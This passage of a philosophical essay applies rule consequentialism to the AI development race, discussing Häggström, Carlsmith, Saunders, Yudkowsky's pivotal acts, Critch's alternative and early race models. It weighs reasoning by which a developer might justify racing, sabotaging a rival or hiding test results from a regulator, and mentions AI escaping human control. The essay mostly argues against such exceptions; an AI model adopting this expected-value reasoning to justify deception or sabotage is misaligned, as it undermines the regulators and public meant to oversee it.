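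Häggström does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them (0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.49). His warning matters to a rule consequentialist, who has to add up the risks that all developers would take under a shared rule, because a risk that looks tolerable for one company's decision can be disastrous if every developer is allowed to take it.

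The taxi case fits racing less well than it fits an ordinary product release. Häggström's passengers are safe if the driver waits, whereas the public faces a rival's system whatever the careful developer does. In a closer analogy, the driver knows that if he waits, a drunk will take the wheel and try the jump later. The passengers might then want the sober driver to go now, but he can ask them first.

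Getting consent from the whole public is harder. Medical ethics gives each patient the right to refuse, but Häggström accepts that giving everyone on Earth a veto over large engineering projects would stop almost all of them. He argues instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he saw nothing like this in 2025. A developer could reply that a rival will not wait for an election. That may sometimes be true, but it justifies acting without consent only while there is no time to seek it, and it does not justify hiding the danger from the public or opposing laws that would give the public a say.

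Häggström also discusses the argument that if one company does not build dangerous AI, someone else will. He thinks this helps to explain what the companies do but does not excuse it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the argument more weight. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains why he joined an AI company although he thinks its technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He does not believe that medical or economic benefits currently justify any company in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his view, the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk, and he supports efforts to stop every company, including his new employer, from imposing it.

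Häggström and Carlsmith have similar goals. Häggström wants regulation and then binding international agreements, and Carlsmith wants enforceable restraint on everyone. They disagree about what a company may do before such restraint exists. Häggström regards the current race as impermissible, while Carlsmith thinks the question of how to act in the meantime is complicated and does not conclude that his company should shut down on its own.

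### Saunders's principles for people in a race

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. His *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) proposes rules for people deciding whether to build dangerous technology before someone else does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what a human can.) Saunders thinks that simply choosing the act with the best expected consequences is unsafe, because a person's picture of the world may be wrong and the people around her may have corrupted her thinking. He thinks it would be better to consider which rules people in a similar situation should adopt, an approach he says is closer to rule consequentialism than to pure act consequentialism.

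His version is looser than Hooker's because he seeks good rules for a small group of people in an unusual position and does not estimate what would happen if nearly everyone grew up accepting them. But he explicitly applies the theory's central idea to AI companies, and he has seen how one of them makes decisions.

Saunders defines racing by the reason a developer gives for its act. Suppose Alice does something that, taken on its own, would be bad for everyone else. If she does it because it improves her chances of beating Bob and she thinks the world will be better off if she wins, she is racing, even if her act does not make Bob go any faster. Saunders adds that if people at a leading Western AI company think slower development would be better, all else equal, their employer is in a race. Anthropic gives a version of Alice's reason in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where it describes its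 work as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones.

Saunders does not forbid racing outright, but says a racer must have an exit strategy. It should write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop, such as having a comfortable lead, or a change in either competitor that made its own victory less valuable. It also needs a plan for stopping. He suggests that an AI company could stop making its models more capable and work on making existing ones more reliable, rather than send everyone home. A written exit condition would make the prevent-disaster clause harder to abuse, because a company that claimed an emergency would have had to say beforehand what would end it.

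A developer must also know how close its rival is before racing. Saunders warns companies not to "race your own shadow", speeding up because they assume, without checking, that the contest is close. A competitor just behind may have got there by copying the leader and may be unable to overtake. If so, the 30% chance of finishing first given to the developer in the worked example is too low, and it has less to gain from racing. Saunders says anyone who wants to race China should rely on people who track data centre construction there, not on rough estimates of how fast China could build. The developer must also estimate how much worse the rival's victory would be than its own. Saunders thinks some Western companies would handle dangerous AI more responsibly than others, but is unsure how large the difference is.

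Finally, a racer must seriously try alternatives. Saunders recommends negotiating even when success seems unlikely, because it requires little compared with racing and cannot work if nobody tries. A country could also attract its rival's best researchers, and companies could compete over safety and reliability.

For any decision that imposes significant risks on others, Saunders would require overwhelming, independently reviewed evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times the harms might be, if the developer was confident that it had not made a tenfold error. In the worked example, racing lowers the total by 4.5 points and raises it by 3, so before the rival reacts its benefits are 1.5 times its harms, which is far short of his standard.

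An episode at OpenAI shows why Saunders wants such questions settled beforehand. While the company was discussing its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous abilities in its models, he noticed that the draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system in the most severe risk category, "Critical". By his account, a senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one, which was in effect a request for a prevent-disaster clause. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such systems unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and the company made one. He remained uneasy because the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers.

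A rule consequentialist should take the executive's question seriously, since releasing the system could in some situations prevent something worse. But a rule that let the chief executive judge when this was so would rely on someone with a great deal to gain from the release. Saunders's principle that people without a conflict of interest should take part in these decisions is a better answer than denying that such a situation could arise.

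### Who may stop the rival

If a careful developer persuades a government to stop its rival, it does not need to win the race or weaken its own safeguards. Officials can demand evidence from both companies and hold them to the same rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for several dangers, including loss of control. Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the policy proposal it published with his essay, that laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough. A company that campaigns for such government powers may hope they will hurt its competitors more than itself. But the tests would apply to its own models too, which makes the proposal easier to trust than a private decision to disable a competitor.

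Governments may also have to stop development abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people knew how to build it safely. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up some of the benefits of AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets during inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but it argues that racing would be worse. These are serious drawbacks, but governments would at least weigh them openly and agree to accept them.

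A government that uses force against another country's AI projects is in a different position. It breaks rules against attacking people and property, so it needs a justification as strong as the clause requires. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States and China, the leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons. A strike on data centres, even one meant to prevent a catastrophe, could therefore lead to nuclear war.

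Private companies have a much weaker claim to use force or sabotage. Saunders allows that sabotage might be better than a dangerous race, but only if someone is behaving recklessly. He would not condone it today, and he would never condone it by anyone except a government. Rule consequentialists have good reason to agree with him about companies. If companies generally accepted that they could sabotage a competitor they thought reckless, each would have to guard against all the others, as neighbours would have to guard their property under a rule that allowed well-meant theft. A company under attack might also retaliate, or hide its work from outsiders who could check its safety.

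A case could still arise in which the evidence was overwhelming, no government would act and sabotage would certainly work. A flat ban would then allow a disaster that a more flexible rule would have prevented. The ideal code might include the ban anyway, because the ban is easy to learn, companies face the temptation repeatedly, and such a clear case seems much less likely than one in which a frightened company wrongly believes the case is clear.

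### Using advanced AI to stop everyone else

A developer that wins the race might use its AI to prevent others from building dangerous systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, calls such an intervention a "pivotal act". *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes his main argument. Yudkowsky argues that building one safe system does not stop a less careful lab from building a deadly one a year later, and that an AI weak enough to be safe without special precautions would be too weak to stop that lab. He concludes that someone would have to learn to control a powerful AI and use it to intervene on a huge scale. He gave the example of destroying the chips that other developers depend on to show how drastic the intervention would have to be, but he was not recommending it.

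Yudkowsky's argument adds a condition that the worked example left out. If a second dangerous system will arrive anyway, finishing first helps only if the winner can stop that system or protect people from it. A company that says only that it should win has not explained how winning would make anyone safer. The case for racing may therefore depend on a plan for preempting, which the developer would need to justify separately.

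Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees that no weak act would be enough, but he thinks this is a reason for a single institution not to try. If a lab intended to stop all the others by force, the others would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and would become more desperate to carry out their own pivotal acts first. The lab would also need employees willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether those employees might one day turn the technology against the lab for their own idea of the greater good.

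Critch's objection is about the effects of being willing to act, which begin long before anyone acts. Rule consequentialists count such effects when they assess a code. Critch does not present himself as a rule consequentialist, but if he is right about how other labs would respond, his argument weighs heavily against allowing private pivotal acts in the ideal code.

As an alternative, Critch proposes a "pivotal process", in which several companies and states bring about the change in separate steps. They might make the internet far more secure, for example, and build a shared system for shutting down AI that had escaped control. He expects this to be safer and more practical than leaving it to one lab, though he does not predict that they would succeed. Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening because it was vague. He wanted to know who would run the system, how they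 would monitor the world's computers and what they would do to countries that refused.

Another reply, in the comments on Critch's post, distinguishes an act that is unlikely to *cause* a bad outcome from one that is unlikely to be *followed by* one. A lab that renounces pivotal acts may be less likely to destroy the world itself, but the world may be no safer, because another lab could still destroy it. The commenter compares this with American regulators who blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. They prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. The distinction is sound, and a consequentialist of either kind has to care about the total risk, whichever lab it comes from. But it does not answer Critch, because his worry about frightened competitors is also about the total risk.

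Much of the dispute depends on how likely disaster is if nobody attempts a pivotal act. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain will see little to lose from a desperate attempt, while someone who puts the chance at 15% will see a great deal to lose. Defenders of pivotal acts reject the comparison with a gamble and say that such an act may be the only thing that would work. Yet each lab would still have to decide that its own act was the right one, and outsiders can't easily check a lab's estimate of the danger. If the permission broadened as a lab grew more pessimistic, the most alarmed lab would have the most freedom, whether or not it was right.

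### The facts a developer would need

A developer can invoke the clause only if its act lowers the total risk after everyone has responded. It must count the rival's reaction, the danger from its own haste and the possibility that the rival still finishes later. If it plans to use its lead to stop the rival, it must also count the risk that the attempt fails or provokes others.

The careful developer must be able to judge both itself and its rival reliably. Saunders doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers, and a company usually knows its rival's safety work only from outside. The two most important errors, trusting itself too much and its rival too little, both favour racing. Independent reviewers who could examine both companies would help, but a rival has little reason to admit reviewers chosen by its competitor.

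Gentler means must also have failed. In the worked example, they would not have to achieve much to do better than racing. If a warning to a regulator cut the rival's risk from 20% to 15%, and the developer kept its own rules, the total would fall to 12%. Even with a 50% chance of success, the warning would reduce the expected total to 13.75%, slightly better than racing achieves when the rival does not react. Companies cannot say negotiation has failed if they have not tried it. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories called for all leading AI developers to negotiate a joint framework for slowing down that outsiders could verify. They wanted this as well as government action because they expected AI to move faster than legislation.

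The last premise is that general acceptance of the exception would not speed everyone up. Carlsmith considers the argument that a company should follow the policy it wants every company to follow, and objects that some competitors seem determined to race ahead whatever anyone else does. If so, the careful developer's restraint will not influence them. Hooker's theory allows for such competitors, but the developer has to be right that its rival is one of them, and not a company that is racing out of fear of the developer. As for rival countries, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

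The history of the leading AI companies suggests that distrust can create more competitors. In Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. This shows how readily capable people conclude that they should build the technology because someone else cannot be trusted with it, though it does not prove that the later companies made the world more dangerous.

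Suppose the rival in the worked example accepts the same exception and sincerely regards the careful developer as the reckless one. Both race, their efforts cancel out, and the developer's chance of finishing first stays at 30%. Racing raises its risk to 10% and the rival's to 25%, so the total risk is 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 25% = 20.5%, compared with 15.5% if neither had raced.

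## Whether the exception turns rule consequentialism into act consequentialism

A developer that races because its own forecast favours racing is judging a single act by its expected results, just as an act consequentialist would. If the ideal code allowed this whenever a rival was reckless, the code's other rules would do very little. Philosophers raised a general version of this worry long before anyone applied it to AI. Podgorski, in *Wouldn’t it be Nice?*, attributes it to David Lyons's 1965 book *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* and to later writers. The argument's target is a simple form of rule consequentialism, which ranks rules by what would happen if everyone complied with them perfectly. It goes as follows:

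1. Suppose that everyone follows some rule, such as "don't steal".
2. In a few situations, stealing would have better results than not stealing.
3. If everyone followed the amended rule "don't steal, except in those situations", the results would be better still.
4. The plain rule is therefore not the best one, and neither is any other rule that ever requires an act with less than the best results.
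5. So the best rules require exactly the acts that act consequentialism requires.

If this is right, rule consequentialism is a complicated way of reaching answers that act consequentialism gives directly.

Podgorski thinks the argument fails, partly because the results of an act can depend on what other people do, a point he credits to Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan. In an invented example, two AI developers can each go slowly or race, and the table gives the chance of catastrophe. The risk is highest when only one races, because nobody else then has a system that can contain the winner's.

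| | Developer B goes slowly | Developer B races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A goes slowly | 5% | 25% |
| Developer A races | 25% | 20% |

If both developers are racing, either one would raise the risk from 20% to 25% by slowing down alone, so each is doing what act consequentialism requires. But the risk would be only 5% if both went slowly. The best rule for the pair would require that, so both are breaking it even though each satisfies act consequentialism.

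The argument also shows only that the theories agree in a world where everyone complies. Woodard (2007), in *A New Argument Against Rule Consequentialism*, notes that rules can match act consequentialism in such a world and still differ from it in ours. In the table, act consequentialism and the rule "go slowly" agree as long as the other developer goes slowly. If the other developer races, following the rule leaves the risk at 25%, while racing would cut it to 20%. The simple theory avoids collapsing into act consequentialism here only because it recommends the riskier option.

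### Temptation and lost trust

Hooker's better reply is that he ranks codes by what would happen if people accepted them, so an amended rule can do worse than a plain one even if it would do better with perfect compliance. Adding dozens of exceptions to a ban on stealing would do more harm than good, because the rule would be harder to teach and people would be more tempted to steal and less able to trust each other. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Hooker asking how much confidence you would have in people who accepted "such highly qualified rules".

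From the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s, most philosophers thought rule consequentialism was untenable because it either collapsed into act consequentialism or was incoherent. Hooker (2021) recounts in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics* how replies of this kind revived interest in the theory. Woodard, who later criticised rule consequentialism on other grounds, called Hooker's answer decisive.

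This argument is decisive against a code with endless exceptions. The broad reading adds only one permission, but one permission can be very broad. The shortest code would contain only the rule "maximise the good", and Hooker rejects it because the effects would be terrible if everyone expected everyone else to kill or steal whenever that seemed best. To keep the permission out of the ideal code, a rule consequentialist has to show that the permission would have similar effects among AI developers.

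### Disasters and near disasters

Hooker keeps the prevent-disaster clause, another broad exception, without his theory collapsing into act consequentialism, because the clause requires a large gain. Let *g* be the expected gain from breaking a rule, and let *T* be the gain that the clause requires before anyone may break it. Maximising act consequentialism requires people to break the rule whenever *g* is greater than zero. The clause applies only when *g* is greater than *T*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a very much larger difference. The theories conflict whenever *g* lies between zero and *T*, which happens often because most temptations to lie or steal in ordinary life fall in that range.

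Arneson (2005), in *Sophisticated rule consequentialism*, calls Hooker's defence of the theory powerful. *Hooker's Consequentialism and the Depth of Moral Experience* (2009) records that he nevertheless argues against including the prevent-disaster clause. His attack raises the awkward question of why, if it is wrong to keep a rule when the result will be a disaster, it is right to keep the rule when the result will be almost as bad.

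Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, describes the kind of case that makes the question hard, in which refusing to kill one innocent person would have very bad but not disastrous results. The refusal is right on Hooker's theory. An act consequentialist such as Peter Railton could admire the character of someone who refused, but would still judge the refusal wrong.

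A rule consequentialist can answer by asking what would happen if the code lowered *T*. People would prevent some near disasters that they now have to allow. They would also break the rule in more cases where they had misjudged the danger, and they would trust one another less. The code should lower *T* only for as long as the extra harm prevented exceeds the extra harm caused. Some near disasters will still fall just below *T*, which is regrettable, but lowering it further would make things worse overall.

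The near disaster also still matters morally, since on Woodard's account the reason to prevent harm applies below the clause's threshold too. Someone with the character that Hooker's code is meant to produce is averse both to breaking the promise and to letting the harm happen, and the larger the harm, the harder she finds the choice.

This answer works only if a lower threshold would lead to more mistakes. That is plausible for killing, where people may act from anger or fear. If a group could recognise near disasters almost perfectly, the case for a high threshold would be much weaker for them. To belong to that group, AI developers would need a remarkable record of judging their rivals accurately.

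### The charge of incoherence

Critics who accept that rule consequentialism does not collapse often call it incoherent instead. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* mentions J. J. C. Smart's example of a man who promises a friend dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, the man realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise. A rule consequentialist who tells him to pay the jockey club seems to choose rules for the good they do and then insist on following one when breaking it would do more good.

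The charge assumes that rule consequentialists have an overriding commitment to maximising the good, but Hooker denies that they need one. Someone could mainly want to act in ways she can defend impartially, believe that following impartially justified rules is a way to do so, and believe that rule consequentialism is the best account of which rules those are. She could then pay the jockey club without contradicting herself. The theory has no such commitment either, because selecting rules by their consequences and judging acts by those rules does not imply that every act must maximise the good.

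Card thinks this reply replaces one problem with another. He argues that a rule consequentialist who gives up the commitment must value something other than good consequences for its own sake, such as agreement with our moral intuitions, which leaves the theory "desperately unmotivated" as a form of consequentialism. He sees a sign of this in Hooker's use of conventional morality to break ties between codes. Law (1999) also accepts that the theory can avoid the original dilemma by dropping the aim of maximising the good, but finds it hard to see why anyone should then believe it.

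Hooker would answer that the theory explains and unifies our convictions about right and wrong better than its competitors do. This reason to believe it does not start from consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia concedes that the defence looks weaker for someone who accepts rule consequentialism because they already judge everything by its consequences.

Derek Parfit eventually used both kinds of argument. In the last volume of *On What Matters*, he argued that the best principles of common-sense morality may also be the ones whose acceptance would make things go best, and that each would then support the other. But he also argued from the premise that what matters most is how well things go. The incoherence charge has more force against the second argument, because someone who starts from that premise has an obvious reason to break a rule when breaking it would make things go better.

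Many people who worry about AI also start there. A company that says it builds dangerous AI because human extinction would be the worst possible outcome has something close to the commitment that Hooker disclaims. It will find it strange that a rule chosen for its consequences may forbid it to reduce the risk of extinction. Widening the prevent-disaster clause would make that seem less strange, but rule consequentialism and act consequentialism would then disagree in fewer cases.

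### Eight billion lives and a small change in risk

There are about eight billion people alive. If an act lowers the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, it prevents an expected

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 deaths.

Even much smaller changes look enormous by the standards of ordinary morality.

| Change in the probability of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive |
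|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80,000,000 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8,000 |
| 0.000001 percentage points | 80 |

These figures leave out future generations. Including them, using the estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, would make each figure more than a million times larger.

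In the ordinary course of business, a frontier AI company might hire a researcher away from a competitor, bring a release forward by a week, or keep a worrying test result from a regulator. People at the company could easily believe that any of these decisions would change the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and nobody could show that they were wrong. With about eight billion people alive, a reduction of that size would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If saving 800,000 lives is enough to justify a lie, and it surely is, they could conclude that they may lie to the regulator.

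Hooker's threshold does almost nothing to prevent this. The expected gain is less than one life only if the decision changes the risk by less than one part in eight billion. In ordinary life *g* usually lies between zero and *T*, but at a frontier developer it almost never does. On the broad reading, the developer may therefore break a rule whenever it expects this to lower the total risk at all. The clause also requires people to prevent disasters, so in these cases the developer must break the rule. Act consequentialism requires the same, so the two theories agree throughout the domain.

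In one respect the broad reading is worse than act consequentialism. Act consequentialists usually recommend simple rules for daily use, so they could easily advise a developer to keep its safety rules and distrust any forecast that favored racing. The broad reading lacks this protection, because rule consequentialists intend the ideal code to guide people's decisions. Under that reading, the code requires developers to do whatever they judge will lower the risk, a way of deciding that nearly all consequentialists advise against.

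The permission would also extend well beyond careful developers. It would allow an engineer who thought her own employer was the reckless company to corrupt its training data, and a protester who thought every AI company was reckless to set fire to a data centre. Each would need only to believe sincerely that the act reduced the probability of extinction by a tiny amount. A company that relied on the broad reading to justify racing would have no principled objection to either act.

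### Requiring that the act would probably work

A rule consequentialist can respond by making the clause depend on more than expected value. The narrow reading requires that breaking the rule would probably prevent the disaster. An act that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points has only a one in ten thousand chance of preventing the disaster, so it does not qualify, however many lives are at stake.

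A theory that ranks codes by expected value can still include a rule that does not depend on expected value, because the reasons for choosing a rule can differ from what the rule requires. A legislature may calculate expected deaths before it sets a speed limit, but drivers do not have to redo the calculation on every journey.

A more serious difficulty is that small reductions in risk add up. Suppose a developer could take a thousand steps, each of which lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Together they would lower it by 10 points, yet the probability condition would forbid any step that broke a rule. Parfit considered pollution, where each person's contribution does imperceptible harm to any one victim but the combined harm is terrible. He concluded that the best explanation of why such acts are wrong appeals to what people do together, not to the separate effects of each act.

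A developer could borrow this idea and argue that we should assess its whole plan under the code. That seems fair, but the plan would still have to be likely to prevent the disaster, and cutting the risk from 20% to 10% would leave half the danger in place. The same assessment should also include the other developers' plans. If each of them also broke its safety rules in a thousand small ways, together they could easily increase the risk.

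### Agreement about AI alone

Rule consequentialists can also point out that the two theories can agree in one domain without being equivalent. Even if both required the same acts of AI companies, they would still differ about the fifty dollars in the rich colleague's desk. Agreement is also sometimes welcome. Both theories imply that people should lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and few people count that against rule consequentialism.

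The defence is correct but less reassuring than it seems. It is harmless for rule consequentialism to agree with act consequentialism about lying to the murderer, because a code that allowed the lie would do better than one that forbade it. But the reasons to prefer firm rules are unusually strong for AI developers, who profit from one of the possible answers. If rule consequentialism also agrees with act consequentialism here, it loses its distinctive advice where people most need it.

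The collapse might spread beyond AI. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and perhaps climate change could also threaten human survival, so a similar calculation would apply to anyone whose work affects them. A voter could reason that her choice of president changes the probability of nuclear war. The more future lives she counted, the smaller that change would need to be for the clause to let her break a rule. If people applying the clause take tiny probabilities of extinction at face value, it could eventually override the rules in much of ordinary life.

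### One exception and a general exception

The theories also differ because one developer's breach may do good even when a general permission would do harm. In the earlier example of the careful developer and its rival, racing lowered the total risk slightly if the rival did not react, but raised it well above its starting level when both developers accepted the exception. An act consequentialist who was sure that the rival would not react would tell the developer to race. A rule consequentialist has to compare codes, and on these figures the code without the exception is better. If general acceptance would have this result, the theories differ about racing itself, and rule consequentialism does not collapse into act consequentialism.

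Act consequentialists can narrow the gap with rule consequentialism by counting the example that a breach sets. Parfit suggested something similar about threats: if someone threatens to have many people killed unless you kill a few, it would plausibly be wrong to give in, because that would encourage more threats. Similarly, a developer that openly breaks its safety rules may encourage others to break theirs. But if it breaks them in secret, it sets no example, and an act consequentialist has no reason of this kind to object. A rule consequentialist still has a reason, because a code that permits secret breaches would affect everyone who accepted it. This disagreement matters in practice because an AI company can often keep a skipped test secret.

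However, if developers would use a shared permission rarely and well, the ideal code would include it, and rule consequentialists would have to accept any resulting agreement with act consequentialism.

### When a narrow clause forbids the act that would have saved everyone

Suppose a defector tells a careful developer in confidence that the rival's system will escape human control within a week. The developer has no time to find other evidence. It could try to disable the system by breaking into the rival's network, with a 30% chance of success. The narrow reading forbids this because the attempt would probably fail and nobody else can check the evidence. If the developer obeys and everyone dies, when the attack would have worked, then a clause meant to prevent disasters has helped to cause one.

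No rule consequentialist can rule out a case in which the rules forbid the best act. Any limit on the prevent-disaster clause will sometimes have that result, and removing the limits would make the theory collapse into act consequentialism again.

Suppose there are a hundred possible situations in which developers would invoke the broad reading but not the narrow one. In one of them, breaking the rule prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain. In the other 99, the developer has misjudged the danger, and breaking the rule adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The broad reading then prevents one catastrophe and causes an expected 99 × 0.02 = 1.98. If each mistake added only half a percentage point, the broad reading would cause an expected 0.495 catastrophes and would be better than the narrow one. The two readings do equally well when each mistake adds about one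 percentage point.

The figures are made up, but they show that, contrary to a common view, the size of the loss of all humanity does not justify accepting any number of false alarms. False alarms also risk that loss, so its size appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The result depends on the proportion of correct judgements and the damage done by mistaken ones.

If the narrow reading belongs to the ideal code, a developer that broke into the network and saved everyone would still have acted wrongly. Few people would want to punish it. Rule consequentialists can soften the verdict, because rules about blame should take into account that the developer acted for a very good reason. But they must still call the act wrong, and anyone who cannot accept this has a reason to prefer act consequentialism or a looser probability condition.

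### Parfit's conditional rules

The broad reading has the form "keep your safety rules unless a rival is reckless, in which case do whatever will lower the risk". Parfit showed that some versions of rule consequentialism cannot assess rules of this form properly. His example was pacifism. If everybody refused to use violence, the world would be peaceful, so a theory that ranks rules by the results of universal compliance will rank pacifism very highly. But some people are violent, and pacifists cannot defend themselves or anyone else against them. Parfit called this the ideal world objection.

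Adding a condition does not solve the problem. Compare these two rules:

- Never use violence, unless someone else uses it first, in which case defend yourself and others.
- Never use violence, unless someone else uses it first, in which case kill as many people as you can.

If everyone complied with either rule, nobody would use violence first, and the second half of the rule would never apply. Universal compliance would have the same results under both rules, so the theory gives no reason to prefer self-defence to massacre.

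In the race between developers A and B, the risk is 5% whether both follow the rule "go slowly", "go slowly unless the other developer races, in which case race", or "go slowly unless the other developer races, in which case bomb its data centres". In a world of careful developers, the broad reading adds no risk because no developer has occasion to use it. It therefore looks harmless, but it may be very dangerous.

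Podgorski considers how the theory might break such ties. It could recommend an act only when all the tied rules agree, but they never agree about what to do once somebody has broken the rule. It could choose the tied rule closest to conventional morality, which is Hooker's method, but this would give terrible results in a society whose conventions required massacre. Or it could choose the tied rule with the best results in the situation at hand, which is always "keep the rule unless others break it, in which case do what has the best consequences". Since somebody nearly always breaks the rule, the theory would then agree with act consequentialism in practice. The broad reading is a rule of this kind, since it treats the rival's recklessness as a breach that releases everyone else.

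Hooker can avoid this problem because he assesses rules by what would happen if 90% of people accepted them, which leaves some people violent and some developers reckless. The calculation then includes the results of both massacre and self-defence, and the broad reading has to be justified by what happens when developers use it. But the results still depend on who belongs to the other 10%. In Podgorski's example, a rule that the wealthiest tenth should give half their income to charity achieves little if they are the ones who reject it.

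### Landmines in distant worlds

Podgorski believes that a theory goes wrong if it bases what people should do on any world, ideal or not, that they have no power to bring about. He imagines two devices. A "goodmine" releases endless happiness, but only if 90% of people accept a rule requiring everyone to do a jumping jack at noon. A "badmine" destroys the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while fewer than 90% accept the rule. Hooker's theory includes the rule in the ideal code because it would have wonderful results at 90% acceptance. But hardly anyone accepts it now, so anyone who obeyed it today would destroy the universe.

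The prevent-disaster clause would normally solve this problem. Podgorski blocks this solution by stipulating that the goodmine produces endless happiness only if the requirement has no exceptions, so a code with an exception for disasters loses that happiness. He thinks the devices exaggerate something real, since universal pacifism also has great benefits that disappear when too few people take part.

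Restraint among AI developers may be like that. A rule that every developer should pause when any of them finds a dangerous ability might work very well if 90% accepted it, but achieve little if most ignored it. But the AI case has no equivalent of Podgorski's stipulation. The benefits of a pause would probably survive a carefully worded exception, so the ideal code could include one.

Some philosophers have tried to make the theory more sensitive to the actual world. Michael Ridge would rank rules by their average results across all rates of acceptance, and Parfit wanted rules that do best at every rate. Podgorski argues that if such a theory ranks rules by compliance and gives actual results decisive weight, it collapses into act consequentialism. We could amend the supposedly best rules to say that one developer, in its exact circumstances today, should do whatever has the best consequences.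 The amended rules would do better in that case and equally well in all the others, so the original rules were not the best. We could repeat the amendment for every developer and every day.

The argument does not work in the same way against theories that rank rules by acceptance. People would have to learn and trust a rule that made an exception for one company on one day, and every other company would want an exception too. Hooker therefore keeps his defence against collapse, but he still has to explain why a developer should care what would happen if 90% of people accepted the code, if the developer's own world is very different. Podgorski's devices make that harder to explain, even if no one will ever encounter one.

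The content of conditional rules can provide part of the explanation. The rule that permits violence in self-defence depends on what actually happens, since it applies only if someone attacks. But it permits proportionate force against the attacker rather than requiring the victim to do whatever has the best results. A rule for developers could likewise permit specific measures when a rival is reckless, such as warning a regulator or withdrawing from an agreement to share research. The narrow reading is also conditional, but it permits only the least harmful act that would probably prevent the disaster. The broad reading collapses into act consequentialism because its second half is open-ended and leaves every later decision to the developer's own calculation.

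### A hybrid of the two theories

A recent proposal, hybrid consequentialism, combines the two theories. As in act consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best outcome, but the goodness of an outcome also includes the value, for the person acting, of doing something that expresses a virtue, in addition to everyone's welfare. A character trait is a virtue only if it would do good in a world where most people had it and is also desirable in the world as it is. The ideal code determines which traits meet the first condition.

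This theory gives sensible answers in several hard cases. In Hooker's lifejacket case, you should keep throwing lifejackets, because saving nine more lives outweighs the value of having done your fair share. A surgeon should not kill a healthy orphan to save five patients with the organs, because the value of respecting each person outweighs the extra lives. You should not do Podgorski's jumping jack, because a habit that destroys the universe is not desirable in the actual world. The theory also answers the charge of incoherence. Even when breaking a rule would produce more welfare, keeping it can still have the best outcome for the person who keeps it, once the value of her honesty or loyalty is counted.

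The hybrid gives much less help with AI, because it puts the value of virtue on the same scale as the lives at stake. In the lifejacket case, doing your fair share must be worth less than nine lives. But if keeping a safety promise adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction, a developer should keep it only if doing so is worth more than 800,000 lives. A defender could give promises far more weight than fair shares, but then the developer would also be forbidden to break the promise to save a city of 700,000 people. With any lower weight, the developer should do whatever it expects will reduce the risk, and the hybrid agrees with act consequentialism here as fully as the broad reading does.

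## What formal models predict if every developer accepted the exception

Whether the broad reading belongs in the ideal code depends on what developers would do if nearly all of them accepted it. Each would judge for itself whether the exception applied, and any developer can regard itself as the careful one. In the earlier example, two developers who both reasoned this way raised the total risk from 15.5% to 20.5%, but the example assumed that both would race. Game theorists instead try to work out what each party would choose, given what it wants and what it expects from the others. They look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice.

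Most models of AI races describe developers that want to win rather than ones that follow a moral code. They are still relevant to the exception, because believing that the world would be safer if it won would motivate a developer much as profit would. The exception would also remove the rule that might have restrained a developer with either motive.

### An early model in which only the winner matters

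*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. The teams expect the first AI to be very powerful, so each has an incentive to skimp on safety to finish first. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

This model's assumptions are fairly favorable to the careful developer. Once one team succeeds, the others stop, and only the winner's precautions affect whether disaster follows. A careful team that wins therefore replaces a dangerous system with a safer one. But every team faces the same temptation to take fewer precautions in order to win.

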